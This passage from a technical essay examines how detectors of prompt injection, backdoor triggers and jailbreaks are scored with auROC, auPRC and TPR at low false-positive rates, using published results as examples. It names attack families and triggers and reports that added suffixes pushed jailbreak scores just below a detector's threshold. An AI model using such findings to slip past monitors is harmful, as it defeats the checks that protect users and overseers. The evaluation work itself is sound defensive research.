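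The same thing happens with a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The detector removes each word of the prompt in turn and checks whether the text becomes much less surprising. On film reviews, its auROC is 0.60 for the trigger "cf", but 0.32 for "I watched 3D movies" and 0.23 for the apology-letter instruction. "cf" is an odd word to find in a review, while the other two attacks are fluent English. Their extra text probably also makes any one odd word in the review matter less, which would lower the poisoned prompt's score.

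A detector can have a very low auROC and still raise few false alarms, because auROC depends only on which of two scores is larger, even when both are tiny. Granite Guardian may score nearly all these prompts far below its threshold and flag almost none of them.

### What the average hides

auROC is also the average TPR over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each. Half of that range consists of settings where the detector flags most clean prompts, which few companies would tolerate. FPRs up to 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the total.

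Two very different ROC curves can have the same area under them. A "steep" detector might catch 60% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, after which its curve rises in a straight line to the top right corner. The curve of a "gradual" detector might rise in a straight line from the origin to a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 41%. The area under each curve is 0.795.

| FPR | TPR of steep detector | TPR of gradual detector |
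|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 2% |
| 10% | 64% | 24% |
| 29% | 71% | 71% |
| 41% | 76% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A company that blocks every flagged prompt would want the steep detector, because the gradual one is nearly useless at any FPR its users would accept. Real detectors with a high auROC can have this weakness too. But the gradual detector would work well as a first check, because every attack scores higher than the lowest-scoring 59% of clean prompts. A company could let those prompts through without missing an attack and send the rest to a slower, more accurate detector.

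Two improvements can raise auROC equally but have different practical effects. McDermott and colleagues proved that correcting any one pair of neighbouring scores that is in the wrong order raises auROC by the same amount. In the toy list, swapping the scores 0.7 and 0.6 would raise auROC to 14/16, or 0.875, and the detector could then catch three attacks without a false alarm instead of two. Swapping 0.4 and 0.3 instead would also raise auROC to 0.875. The detector would still catch only two attacks without a false alarm, but it could catch all four with one false alarm instead of two.

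If one detector's curve lies above another's everywhere, the first detector has the higher TPR at every FPR, and how we average matters little. Hand expects this to be uncommon, because researchers tend to compare classifiers with similar performance. In an earlier comparison that Hand cites, a single classifier was best across the whole curve on only one of ten datasets.

Some researchers calculate the area over only part of the FPR range. For FPRs up to 1%, the average TPR is 30% for the steep detector and 1.2% for the gradual one. This partial area separates the two detectors clearly, but a range chosen after seeing the results could favour either one.

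### Pooling attacks and datasets

Researchers often combine several kinds of attack into one test. If all the attacks are compared with the same clean prompts, the pooled auROC is the average of the auROCs for each kind, weighted by the number of attacks of that kind. The result therefore depends on the mix of attacks as well as on the detector.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports separate results for nine collections of attacks, each compared with the same pool of clean prompts. The detectors are probes that read a language model's internal activations. For probes on a Llama model, auROC ranges from 0.80 on the collection behind UniGuardian's 116-prompt set to 0.983 on AdvBench, a list of harmful requests. Combining these two collections with nine AdvBench attacks for every one from the other would give an auROC of about 0.96, and reversing the ratio would give about 0.82. According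 to the paper, changes in its figures are more reliable than the figures themselves, because the probes' scores are offset differently for each collection.

An average can also hide large changes. In one experiment, the researchers added a suffix called "reflect" before reading the activations. The mean auROC over the nine collections fell only from 0.897 to 0.893, but auROC rose from 0.80 to 0.89 on the hardest collection and fell from 0.83 to 0.63 on a collection of attempts to extract a password.

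When each dataset has its own clean prompts, pooling the datasets creates pairs that compare a poisoned prompt from one dataset with a clean prompt from another. These pairs can lower auROC. Suppose a detector scores every poisoned email 0.4, every clean email 0.2, every poisoned web page 0.9 and every clean web page 0.7. Its auROC is 1 on each dataset. If we pool equal numbers of all four, a quarter of the pairs compare a poisoned email with a clean web page. The poisoned email scores lower in these pairs, so auROC drops to 0.75.

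Pooling can also make a useless detector look good. Suppose 90% of the prompts in one dataset are poisoned and 10% in another of the same size. A detector that gives every prompt in the first dataset 0.8 and every prompt in the second 0.2 has an auROC of 0.5 on each. Its auROC on the pooled set is 0.90, even though its scores only show which dataset a prompt came from.

Some real pools are even more lopsided. Fomin merged two of the 18 collections before testing, and 11 of the resulting 17 contain only attacks or only clean prompts. Because auROC compares attacks with clean prompts, it can't be computed within any of these 11, and every pair that includes one of their prompts spans two collections. A detector could therefore get a high pooled auROC partly by recognising which collection a prompt came from.

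The lower figure in the email example is the right one for a company that uses a single threshold for everything, because no single threshold can separate those attacks from the clean prompts. If the company can set different thresholds for emails and web pages, the separate figures are more relevant.

### Hand's objection and a reply

Hand accepts that auROC can mislead when curves cross, but considers another problem more serious. Hand showed that auROC, when read as a summary of the harm a detector's errors do, weighs false alarms against missed attacks differently for different detectors. A company choosing a threshold has to weigh the same two errors, but their relative harm depends on the company's situation, not on which detector it tests.

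On a balanced test set, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the slope of the ROC curve is greater than the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed attack. The steep detector's curve first gains 60 points of TPR for one point of FPR, a slope of 60, and then has a slope of 0.4. The gradual detector's curve has a slope of 2.4 until it reaches a TPR of 100%, then is flat.

Hand proved that auROC is a rescaled average of the loss at the best thresholds for different cost ratios, where the weight on each ratio depends on how many of the detector's scores lie on the corresponding part of its curve. About 30% of the steep detector's scores lie on the first part and 70% on the second. Using its auROC therefore amounts to assuming a 30% chance that a false alarm costs 60 times as much as a missed attack, and a 70% chance that it costs 0.4 times as much. For the gradual detector,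 the assumption is a 70% chance that a false alarm costs 2.4 times as much and a 30% chance that it costs nothing. A company's beliefs about these costs would not depend on which detector it was testing.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of misclassification costs for every classifier, with the most weight on cases where the two kinds of error are about equally serious. Like auROC, it is higher for better classifiers and has a maximum of 1, but it depends on prevalence. On a balanced set, H barely separates the two detectors either, at 0.435 for the steep one and 0.439 for the gradual one. A company that can't tolerate an FPR above 1% would need a cost distribution that reflects this limit.

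Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem arises only because Hand assumes that users always pick the best threshold for their costs. They consider this too optimistic, since the best threshold on one set of data may not be the best on the next. They instead imagine picking a random example from the test set and using its score as the threshold, with all cost ratios (adjusted for prevalence) equally likely. The expected loss is then

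(1 − auROC)/2 + 1/4

The distribution of costs is now the same for every detector, and a higher auROC always means a lower expected loss. But even a perfect detector has an expected loss of 0.25, because a threshold chosen at random is often a bad one. A company that sets its threshold with clean prompts, as Lin and colleagues recommend, should do much better. The reply therefore makes auROC a consistent measure of loss only when thresholds are chosen at random, which no sensible company would do.

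Flach and colleagues also point out that the objection doesn't affect the pair-counting meaning of auROC. The chance that a random attack scores higher than a random clean prompt doesn't depend on how missed attacks and false alarms are weighted, and it means the same thing for every detector. But it doesn't measure how much harm a detector's errors would do.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, later made the objection without using costs. They treat each score as the probability that a case is positive. auROC then corresponds to an average accuracy over possible thresholds, but the detector's own scores determine how likely each threshold is. Comparing detectors by auROC would therefore mean expecting to use a threshold of 0.9 with one detector and not with another, even though 0.9 means the same probability for both.

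They accept one use in which auROC is consistent. A security team may have time to examine only a fixed share of prompts, so it takes the highest-scoring ones, and the threshold depends on the detector for a good reason. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the average TPR is

prevalence/2 + (1 − prevalence) × auROC

and the detector with the higher auROC is the better choice. Hand and Anagnostopoulos say that this assumption is seldom if ever appropriate. A team that can read 200 of the 100,000 prompts it receives each day is not equally likely to read 90,000 of them.

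## What auPRC measures when half the prompts are poisoned

A security team that reads only the most suspicious prompts cares most about the top of a detector's ranking. auPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, gives the top more weight than auROC does. The curve shows how precision changes with recall, or TPR, as we lower the threshold.

### Average precision

In the previous section's toy list, the poisoned prompts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the clean ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Each time the threshold drops below a poisoned prompt's score, recall rises by 0.25.

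| Lowest score flagged | Poisoned prompts flagged | Clean prompts flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

Average precision, the usual way to calculate auPRC, is the mean of the last column, 0.854. If several prompts can share a score, the formula is

average precision = Σ_k (R_k − R_(k−1)) × P_k

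where R_k and P_k are the recall and precision when the threshold is the k-th highest distinct score, and R_0 is 0. A clean prompt adds no recall, so it contributes nothing itself, but it lowers the precision at every poisoned prompt below it.

Some software instead joins the points of the curve with straight lines and measures the area underneath (the trapezoidal area). For the toy list this gives 0.835, which is close. But Davis and Goadrich (2006) warn in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that straight lines are incorrect here, and the error can be large when many prompts have the same score. Suppose a detector gives every prompt in a balanced set a score of 0. Its curve has one real point, at recall 1 and precision 0.5. If the software adds a starting point at recall 0 and precision 1, the area under the line between them is 0.75. Average precision is 0.5, which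 seems right for a detector that can't tell attacks from benign prompts.

In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) compared ten tools, which they estimate have been used in more than 3,000 studies. For one classifier of immune cells, the tools gave six different auPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. In a contest to predict a pregnancy complication, one team came first out of thirteen according to some tools and last according to others. Chen, Miao and colleagues recommend that researchers state which tool and method they used.

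### Adding clean prompts

If we copy the clean prompts in the toy list so that each appears ten times, auROC stays at 0.8125 but average precision falls to about 0.60. The first two poisoned prompts still outscore every clean one, so the precision there is still 1. The third poisoned prompt now comes after ten clean prompts instead of one, so the precision there falls from 3/4 to 3/13, and at the fourth it falls from 4/6 to 4/24.

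A detector that scores prompts at random flags a random sample of them, so its precision at any threshold, and therefore its auPRC, is roughly the prevalence of attacks. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives this baseline as 0.5 for a balanced set and 0.09 for a set with ten negatives for each positive. An auPRC of 0.60 is therefore far better than guessing on the enlarged toy list, but only a little better on a balanced set.

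A perfect detector has an auPRC of 1 at any prevalence, as *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) notes. The paper, which is about detecting a rare heart condition in data with about 471 negatives for each positive, warns against comparing average precision between datasets with different prevalence.

On a large balanced test set, the lowest possible auPRC, computed as average precision, is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. A detector that scores every clean prompt above every poisoned one still gets this much, because precision climbs to 0.5 by the time it has flagged everything. On film reviews with the "cf" backdoor, Granite Guardian has an auROC of 0.129 and an auPRC of 0.328. That auPRC is close to the worst any detector could get, though it may look mediocre.

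### What the ROC curve already tells us

For a test set with prevalence π,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

and when the classes are equal in size, this simplifies to

precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR)

A detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% therefore has a precision of 8/9, or 89%, on any balanced set. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) uses the general relationship to predict how the precision-recall curve changes with the class ratio. Anyone with a detector's ROC curve can draw its precision-recall curve for any prevalence without running the detector again.

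On a balanced test set, auROC and auPRC summarise the same ROC curve, so reporting both provides no separate evidence about how a detector performs when attacks are rare.

Two detectors with the same auROC can still have different auPRCs on a balanced test set. The previous section's "steep" and "gradual" detectors both have an auROC of 0.795, but the steep one catches far more attacks at low FPRs. On a large balanced set, the steep detector's auPRC is 0.85 and the gradual detector's is 0.71.

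### The extra weight on high scores

Suppose a detector ranks 100 poisoned prompts above 100 clean ones, with one exception. If the exception is a clean prompt with the highest score, auROC is 0.99 and average precision is 0.958. If it is instead a poisoned prompt with the lowest score, auROC is still 0.99 but average precision is 0.995. The false alarm at the top lowers average precision about eight times as much as the missed attack at the bottom.

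As the previous section explained, auROC is 1 minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at each poisoned prompt's score in turn. McDermott and colleagues show that auPRC has a similar formula, but with each FPR divided by the flag rate, which is the share of all prompts, poisoned or clean, that the detector flags at that threshold:

auPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / flag rate)

For the toy list, the ratios of FPR to flag rate are 0, 0, 0.25/0.5 and 0.5/0.75. Their average is 0.292, and subtracting half of that from 1 gives an auPRC of 0.854 again. The flag rate is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it makes false alarms there count for more.

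In the previous section's toy example, swapping the scores 0.7 and 0.6 raises auROC as much as swapping 0.4 and 0.3. But the first swap raises average precision to 0.917, while the second raises it to only 0.888.

Correcting the higher-ranked of two mistakes doesn't always raise auPRC more, although McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that it does. Suppose a detector ranks four clean prompts first, then four poisoned, one clean and one poisoned. Swapping the fourth and fifth prompts corrects the higher mistake and raises average precision by 0.010, while swapping the last two corrects the lower mistake and raises it by 0.011. This can happen only if most of the prompts ranked at or above the higher mistake's poisoned prompt are clean, so it shouldn't matter much for a useful detector on a balanced set.

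The extra weight on the top also depends on prevalence, so changing the class ratio can change which detector has the higher auPRC. Suppose the gradual detector improved enough to catch every attack at an FPR of 15% instead of 41%. Its auPRC on a balanced set would be 0.87, just above the steep detector's 0.85. With ten clean prompts for each poisoned one, its auPRC would be 0.40, well below the steep detector's 0.59.

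### The older case for auPRC

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that say auPRC is the better measure when positives are rare. Of these, 167 cite nothing for the claim, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it. The most common source is Davis and Goadrich, cited by 144 papers. According to McDermott and colleagues, Davis and Goadrich argue that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative when the classes are unequal in size, but never that researchers should prefer the *area* under it. The curve shows the precision at a particular recall, which can't be recovered from the area.

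Saito and Rehmsmeier make a case for auPRC. They simulated two classifiers that both have an auROC of 0.8, one of which is much better at ranking positives at the top. They tested both on 1,000 positives, first with 1,000 negatives and then with 10,000. At one threshold, the weaker classifier finds 500 positives, with 160 false alarms in the first test and 1,600 in the second. Its precision falls from about 76% to 24%, while its position on the ROC curve stays the same.

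auPRC also separates the two classifiers. The score distributions in the simulation imply values of 0.84 and 0.74 on the balanced set, and 0.51 and 0.23 on the unbalanced one. So the better classifier already leads when the classes are equal. The difference comes from the weight on high scores, and having fewer positives makes it larger.

They found similar disagreements with real data. In a test of programs that search for genes of small RNA molecules, with 819 positives and 11,060 negatives, the two best programs had auROCs of 0.992 and 0.991, but the second had a clearly higher auPRC, 0.976 compared with 0.945.

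*VAE-Inf* (2026), which introduces a classifier for rare cases such as card fraud, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier and adds that abundant normal samples may dominate auROC. That isn't quite the problem, since adding more samples of the same kind doesn't change the expected auROC. A better argument is that when positives are rare, a small change in FPR can change precision a lot while barely changing auROC. In the card-fraud data, 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent. If a classifier catches all the fraud and its FPR falls from 1% to 0.1%, its auROC can rise by at most 0.01, but its precision rises from about 15% to 63%. On a balanced set, the same improvement would raise precision only from 99.0% to 99.9%. Researchers who use this argument to justify auPRC therefore need a test set where positives are rare, or need to adjust the precision to a low prevalence.

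McDermott and colleagues recommend choosing a model mainly by auPRC when false alarms do much more harm than misses, and mainly by auROC when misses do more harm or the relative harm is unknown. A company that blocks every flagged prompt may be in the first situation, and one that sends flagged prompts to a second, more careful check may be in the second. In both situations, they still encourage researchers to report both areas and the curves.

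They also warn against auPRC when a test set mixes groups with different prevalence. In a simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive, and the classifier started with an auROC of about 0.85. When they repeatedly chose the changes that most improved overall auPRC, the higher-prevalence group gained much more, and in one version the other group's auROC fell. Their results on real data were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence, but the bias grew as prevalence diverged. A team that tunes a detector for auPRC on a mixture of web pages and emails, with most of the attacks in the web pages, could neglect the emails without noticing.

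### Disagreements in UniGuardian's results

Lin and colleagues write that UniGuardian consistently has the highest auROC and auPRC, but their results on prompt injection and jailbreaks include several exceptions. SmoothLLM beats it on both measures for film reviews with the 3-billion-parameter victim model and for the Open Question set with the 8-billion-parameter one. In four other cases, one detector has the highest auROC and another has the highest auPRC. Each table cell gives auROC, then auPRC.

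| Test set and victim model | UniGuardian | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, 3B | 0.8681, 0.8698 | SmoothLLM: 0.8604, 0.8807 |
| Jailbreak, 32B | 0.8554, 0.8518 | SmoothLLM: 0.8460, 0.8628 |
| Open Question, 70B | 0.8105, 0.7515 | SmoothLLM: 0.8039, 0.7971 |
| Jailbreak, 70B | 0.8294, 0.8404 | Language-model detector: 0.8444, 0.7997 |

In the first three rows, UniGuardian leads on auROC and SmoothLLM leads on auPRC, so their ROC curves must cross. If UniGuardian's curve were higher everywhere, it would have a lower FPR and therefore higher precision at every recall, and it would lead on auPRC too. SmoothLLM probably gives fewer clean prompts very high scores, while UniGuardian is better at separating attacks from clean prompts at lower scores. A company that can tolerate few false alarms might therefore prefer SmoothLLM, based on these tests. But the gaps on the Jailbreak set are only about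 0.01, on 262 prompts, so chance could easily explain them.

The last row has a different explanation. The language-model detector outputs only yes or no, so its ranking has just two levels. A detector with finer scores can have a precision close to 1 among the prompts it scores as most suspicious, which raises its average precision, while a yes-or-no detector has the same precision for all the attacks it flags. The language-model detector might have a higher auPRC if it output a probability instead.

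### How the success filter changes auPRC

Suppose a test set starts with equal numbers of poisoned and clean prompts, and researchers remove the failed attacks. If a share a of the attacks succeeded, the new prevalence is

a / (1 + a)

At a success rate of 40%, there are 40 poisoned prompts for every 100 clean ones, and the prevalence is 0.286. The table shows how this affects the steep and gradual detectors, assuming their ROC curves for successful attacks are the same with every victim model. Both detectors have an auROC of 0.795 in every row.

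| Attack success rate | Prevalence after filtering | auPRC of steep detector | auPRC of gradual detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 0.286 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.167 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.091 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The second column is also the auPRC of a detector that guesses. Every detector's auPRC is lower when the victim model resists attacks well. The steep detector scores higher than the gradual one on either model, but a reader might conclude the opposite if one paper reports 0.71 for the gradual detector on a model that every attack fools, and another reports 0.59 for the steep detector on a model that resists 90% of attacks.

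Filtering can therefore lower a detector's auPRC even when the detector separates the classes just as well as before. For example, the text-based detector from the section on failed attacks catches 60% of attacks, successful or not, and flags 1% of clean prompts. With 100 attempted attacks and 100 clean prompts, its precision is 60/61, or 98.4%. If the filter leaves only 40 attacks, the detector's precision falls to 24/25, or 96%.

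The simplest remedy is to remove clean prompts at random until the classes are equal again. Lin and colleagues drew equal numbers for their test of adversarial tags. But removing clean prompts wastes data, and the result depends partly on which ones remain. Researchers can instead keep them all and calculate precision for a prevalence of 50%. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) explains that TPR and FPR don't depend on the class ratio, so they are enough to estimate precision at any prevalence. If 40% of attacks succeed, this calculation is equivalent to counting each clean prompt as 0.4 of a prompt.

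Adjusting auPRC for its baseline doesn't stop it from depending on the share of positives in the test set. We could rescale it as (auPRC − π) / (1 − π), so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. The steep detector would then score 0.70 on the balanced set but only 0.55 at a success rate of 10%, and the gradual one would fall from 0.42 to 0.12.

### Recovering the number of attacks

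Because auPRC depends on prevalence, published results can reveal how many attacks were in a test set. This works best for detectors with hard outputs. Their average precision has only two terms, one for the prompts they flag and one for all the rest:

average precision = TPR × precision + (1 − TPR) × prevalence

The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 has an auROC of 0.5839 and an auPRC of 0.5651 on the 116-prompt Prompt Injections set with the 3-billion-parameter victim model. To work out which errors would produce these figures, we need the number of attacks in the set. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which tests rule-based detectors on the same prompts, counts 60 attacks and 56 benign prompts.

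Two other sources support this count. *How to Prevent Prompt Injections*, by deepset, which assembled the collection, gives the totals as 662 prompts, 263 of them injections. Fomin lists 546 prompts from the collection, 37.2% of them malicious, or 203. If those 546 are the training portion, 116 prompts are left for testing, 60 of them injections.

For a yes-or-no detector, auROC is the average of the TPR and the share of clean prompts left unflagged. With 60 attacks and 56 clean prompts, three combinations of attacks flagged and clean prompts left unflagged give an auROC of 0.5839.

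| Attacks flagged (of 60) | Clean prompts flagged (of 56) | auROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 13 | 0.5839 | 0.5698 |
| 39 | 27 | 0.5839 | 0.5651 |
| 54 | 41 | 0.5839 | 0.5633 |

Only the second combination matches the published auPRC. Joining its points with straight lines would have given about 0.711, so Lin and colleagues almost certainly calculated average precision.

If all 56 clean prompts were in the test, fewer than 60 attacks could not have produced both published figures. This suggests that the filter removed none of the 60 attacks, as the 8-billion-parameter version's results suggested. The inference relies on rounded numbers and assumes that the detector gave only yes-or-no answers.

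The same method works for the Jailbreak set. A detector that gives every prompt the same answer has an auPRC equal to the prevalence of attacks. Prompt Guard's auROC of 0.5000 and auPRC of 0.5305 fit such a detector on a set with 139 attacks among 262 prompts. The language-model detector's results also fit the full set. With the 3-billion-parameter victim model, its auROC of 0.8263 and auPRC of 0.7741 match flagging 128 of the 139 attacks and 33 of the 123 clean prompts. With the 70-billion-parameter model, its scores match flagging 124 attacks and 25 clean prompts.

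Film reviews with the apology-letter instruction provide an even more sensitive check. With the 3-billion-parameter victim model, OpenAI's moderation service has an auROC of 0.5000 and an auPRC of 0.4997, the scores it would get by flagging nothing in a set of 910 poisoned and 911 clean reviews. With one fewer attack in the set, the auPRC would have been 0.4995. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 also has an auPRC of 0.4997 with two other victim models. Its auROC is 0.4962 with both, which is consistent with flagging seven clean reviews and no attacks.

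All 910 attacks probably remained. Removing clean reviews to balance a smaller set could also produce 0.4997, but only if that set happened to have one more clean review than poisoned ones. It seems more likely that these rows include failed attacks than that the apology instruction worked every time. Complete success is possible, especially since the judge accepted any reply containing "sorry", but it would require three different victim models to give such a reply to all 910 reviews.

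## From a balanced test set to real traffic

Half the prompts in a typical test set are attacks, but a company's real traffic might contain one attack in a thousand prompts, or fewer. A detector can keep the same TPR and FPR in real traffic and still have far lower precision.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Suppose a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% screens 100,000 prompts, 100 of which are attacks. It flags 90 of the attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean prompts. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged prompts are attacks, so its precision is 1.8%. On a balanced test set, it would have a precision of 95%.

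The previous section's formula, precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR), gives the same results. The number of attacks caught per false alarm is often easier to work with:

attacks caught per false alarm = (TPR / FPR) × π / (1 − π)

In the example, TPR / FPR is 18 and there is one attack for every 999 clean prompts, so the detector catches 18 attacks for every 999 false alarms. A precision of 50% would require a TPR / FPR of 999. Raising the TPR from 90% to 100% would hardly help, but lowering the FPR from 5% to 0.09% would bring the precision to 50%. The table gives the precision of a detector with a TPR of 90%.

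| FPR | Half of prompts are attacks | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.7% | 66.7% | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 90.9% | 47.6% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.1% | 47.4% |

The three detectors look almost equally precise on a balanced set, but when attacks are rare, the one with the lowest FPR is about 27 times as precise as the one with the highest.

Security researchers knew about this problem long before language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers programs that search computer logs for intrusions. In its main example, a small office network produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even a program that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The TPR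 matters much less, since lowering it from 100% to 70% at the stricter FPR reduces precision only from 66% to 58%.

Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a person would put up with. No one had studied this for intrusion detection, but research on power stations and factories suggested that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the first example, attacks are 18 times as common among the flagged prompts as in the traffic as a whole, so a company could send the flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate check. If it blocked them instead, it would turn away one in twenty legitimate prompts.

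False alarms are more disruptive in agents, because one task can involve many tool outputs. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any clean tool output in it. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's clean outputs, which would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks, even though each involved only about 3.5 outputs. If a task involves 50 outputs and false alarms are independent, an FPR of 1% would block about 40% of tasks, and an FPR of 0.1% would block about 5%.

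### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

Companies often don't know how common attacks are, which they need to know to calculate a detector's precision on real traffic. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting TPR at a fixed low FPR, as Liu did at 1%. Anyone with an estimate of attack prevalence can then calculate the precision.

A TPR is hard to interpret without its FPR. Fomin used a language model as a detector and tried four wordings of its instructions. The model caught 11% of indirect injections at an FPR of 1.4% with one wording, and 93% at an FPR of 18.9% with another. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, precision would be below 1% with either wording.

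*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) made an influential case for measuring TPR at a low FPR. Its subject was privacy attacks that try to work out whether an example was in a model's training data. One simple method guesses that an example was in the data if the model predicts it unusually well. It was right 60% of the time on a balanced set. But among the 1% of examples it rated most likely to be training data, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was 0%. The method was good at identifying examples that were not in the data, which is little use to an attacker trying to expose a person's records.

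The "gradual" detector from the section on auROC has the same weakness, since it catches only 2% of attacks at an FPR of 1%.

Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the whole ROC curve with logarithmic axes. FPRs below 1% take up only a hundredth of the width of a linear plot, but on a logarithmic axis the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%.

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to prompt injection. The researchers were particularly concerned about companies that run a detector on everything sent to a model. Most of that traffic may be ordinary chat, where users have little reason to inject instructions into their own conversations, so nearly every flag on chat would be a false alarm. They trained detectors on a mixture of chat and application prompts, then compared them with existing detectors on about 24,000 prompts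 from other collections.

| Detector | auROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

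The two PromptShield detectors have similar auROCs, but at an FPR of 1% the larger one catches more than twice as many attacks. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the larger detector's precision would be about 9% at an FPR of 1% and 40% at 0.1%. But lowering the FPR to 0.1% would raise the share of attacks it misses from about a twentieth to about a third.

Prompt Guard has a higher auROC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at an FPR of 1%. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better at low FPRs, but in their results Prompt Guard leads at 0.1% and InjecGuard leads again at 0.05%. A ranking at one low FPR may not hold at another, so it helps to report results at several.

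Prompt Guard's FPR fell to about 1% only at a threshold of 0.99988. At the default of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of clean prompts. Meta had reported a TPR of 71% at an FPR of 1% on its own test. Part of the gap may be because Jacob and colleagues counted only the detector's injection label and not its jailbreak label.

Some of the zeros in the table are there because the smaller PromptShield detector could reach an FPR of 0.05% only by flagging nothing. Too many clean prompts were probably tied at or near the maximum score.

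### How a high auROC can go with almost no detections

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim and colleagues tested five jailbreak detectors with four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. Four of the detectors use the model's internals:

- GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of known unsafe prompts.
- MTK stores 800 malicious and 800 benign example prompts. At each layer of the model, it measures how many malicious examples are mixed in among the benign ones closest to the new prompt, and it gives unusual patterns a high score.
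- HiddenDetect looks for internal signals related to refusal.
- The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on MTK's 1,600 examples.

The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, looks for stretches of text to which a language model assigns low probability. The attacks came from twelve families of published jailbreaks, including requests translated into Zulu, requests split into smaller parts, persuasive rewordings and automatically generated suffixes.

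SAA, one family of attacks, puts a harmful request into a template and adds a suffix. On Llama-3, MTK had an auROC of 0.918 for this family. But with a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean prompts, it caught 0.2% of the attacks, or one out of 500.

On average, then, 8.2% of clean prompts outscore an SAA prompt. If every SAA prompt had the same score, with 8.2% of clean prompts above it, a threshold that flags 5% of clean prompts would catch none of the attacks, while one that flags 9% would catch them all. The average TPR over all FPRs would still be high, at 91.8%, because the TPR would be 100% at every FPR above 8.2%.

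The real scores seem to be bunched in this way. On Llama-2, MTK's TPR for SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, an auROC of 0.918 would give a TPR of about 55% on Llama-3 at the threshold's actual FPR of 3.2%.

All the original SAA prompts contain the same harmful request, which might explain why their scores are so similar. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore made 850 new prompts with different requests. On Llama-3, MTK still caught only 0.7% of them, compared with 96.9% of them without the suffixes. The suffix apparently lowered the scores of very different requests to just below the threshold.

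We can calculate how little auROC implies about detection at a given FPR, f. To the left of f, the ROC curve can't be higher than the TPR at f. To the right, it can't be higher than 1. The area is therefore at most f × TPR + (1 − f), and rearranging gives

TPR at f ≥ 1 − (1 − auROC) / f

A detector with an auROC as high as 0.95 can still catch no attacks at an FPR of 5%, and one with an auROC as high as 0.99 can catch none at an FPR of 1%. We can infer from the larger PromptShield detector's auROC of 0.998 that its TPR is at least about 80% at an FPR of 1%, but we can't infer anything about its TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

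The auROC also sets an upper limit on the TPR at an FPR of f. The ROC curve never falls, so the area under it is at least (1 − f) × TPR, and the TPR can't be higher than auROC / (1 − f). UniGuardian's lowest auROC on the apology-letter injections was 0.78, so its TPR at an FPR of 1% could be anywhere from 0% to 79%. If the scores were bell-shaped, it would be about 11%.

The next table gives the results on Llama-3, averaged over the twelve attack families. The researchers set each threshold on real user prompts and measured the FPR on 500 others.

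| Detector | Mean auROC | Mean TPR, 1% budget | Actual FPR, 1% budget | Mean TPR, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 0.6% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 0.6% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 0.4% | 68.3% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 1.0% | 23.3% |
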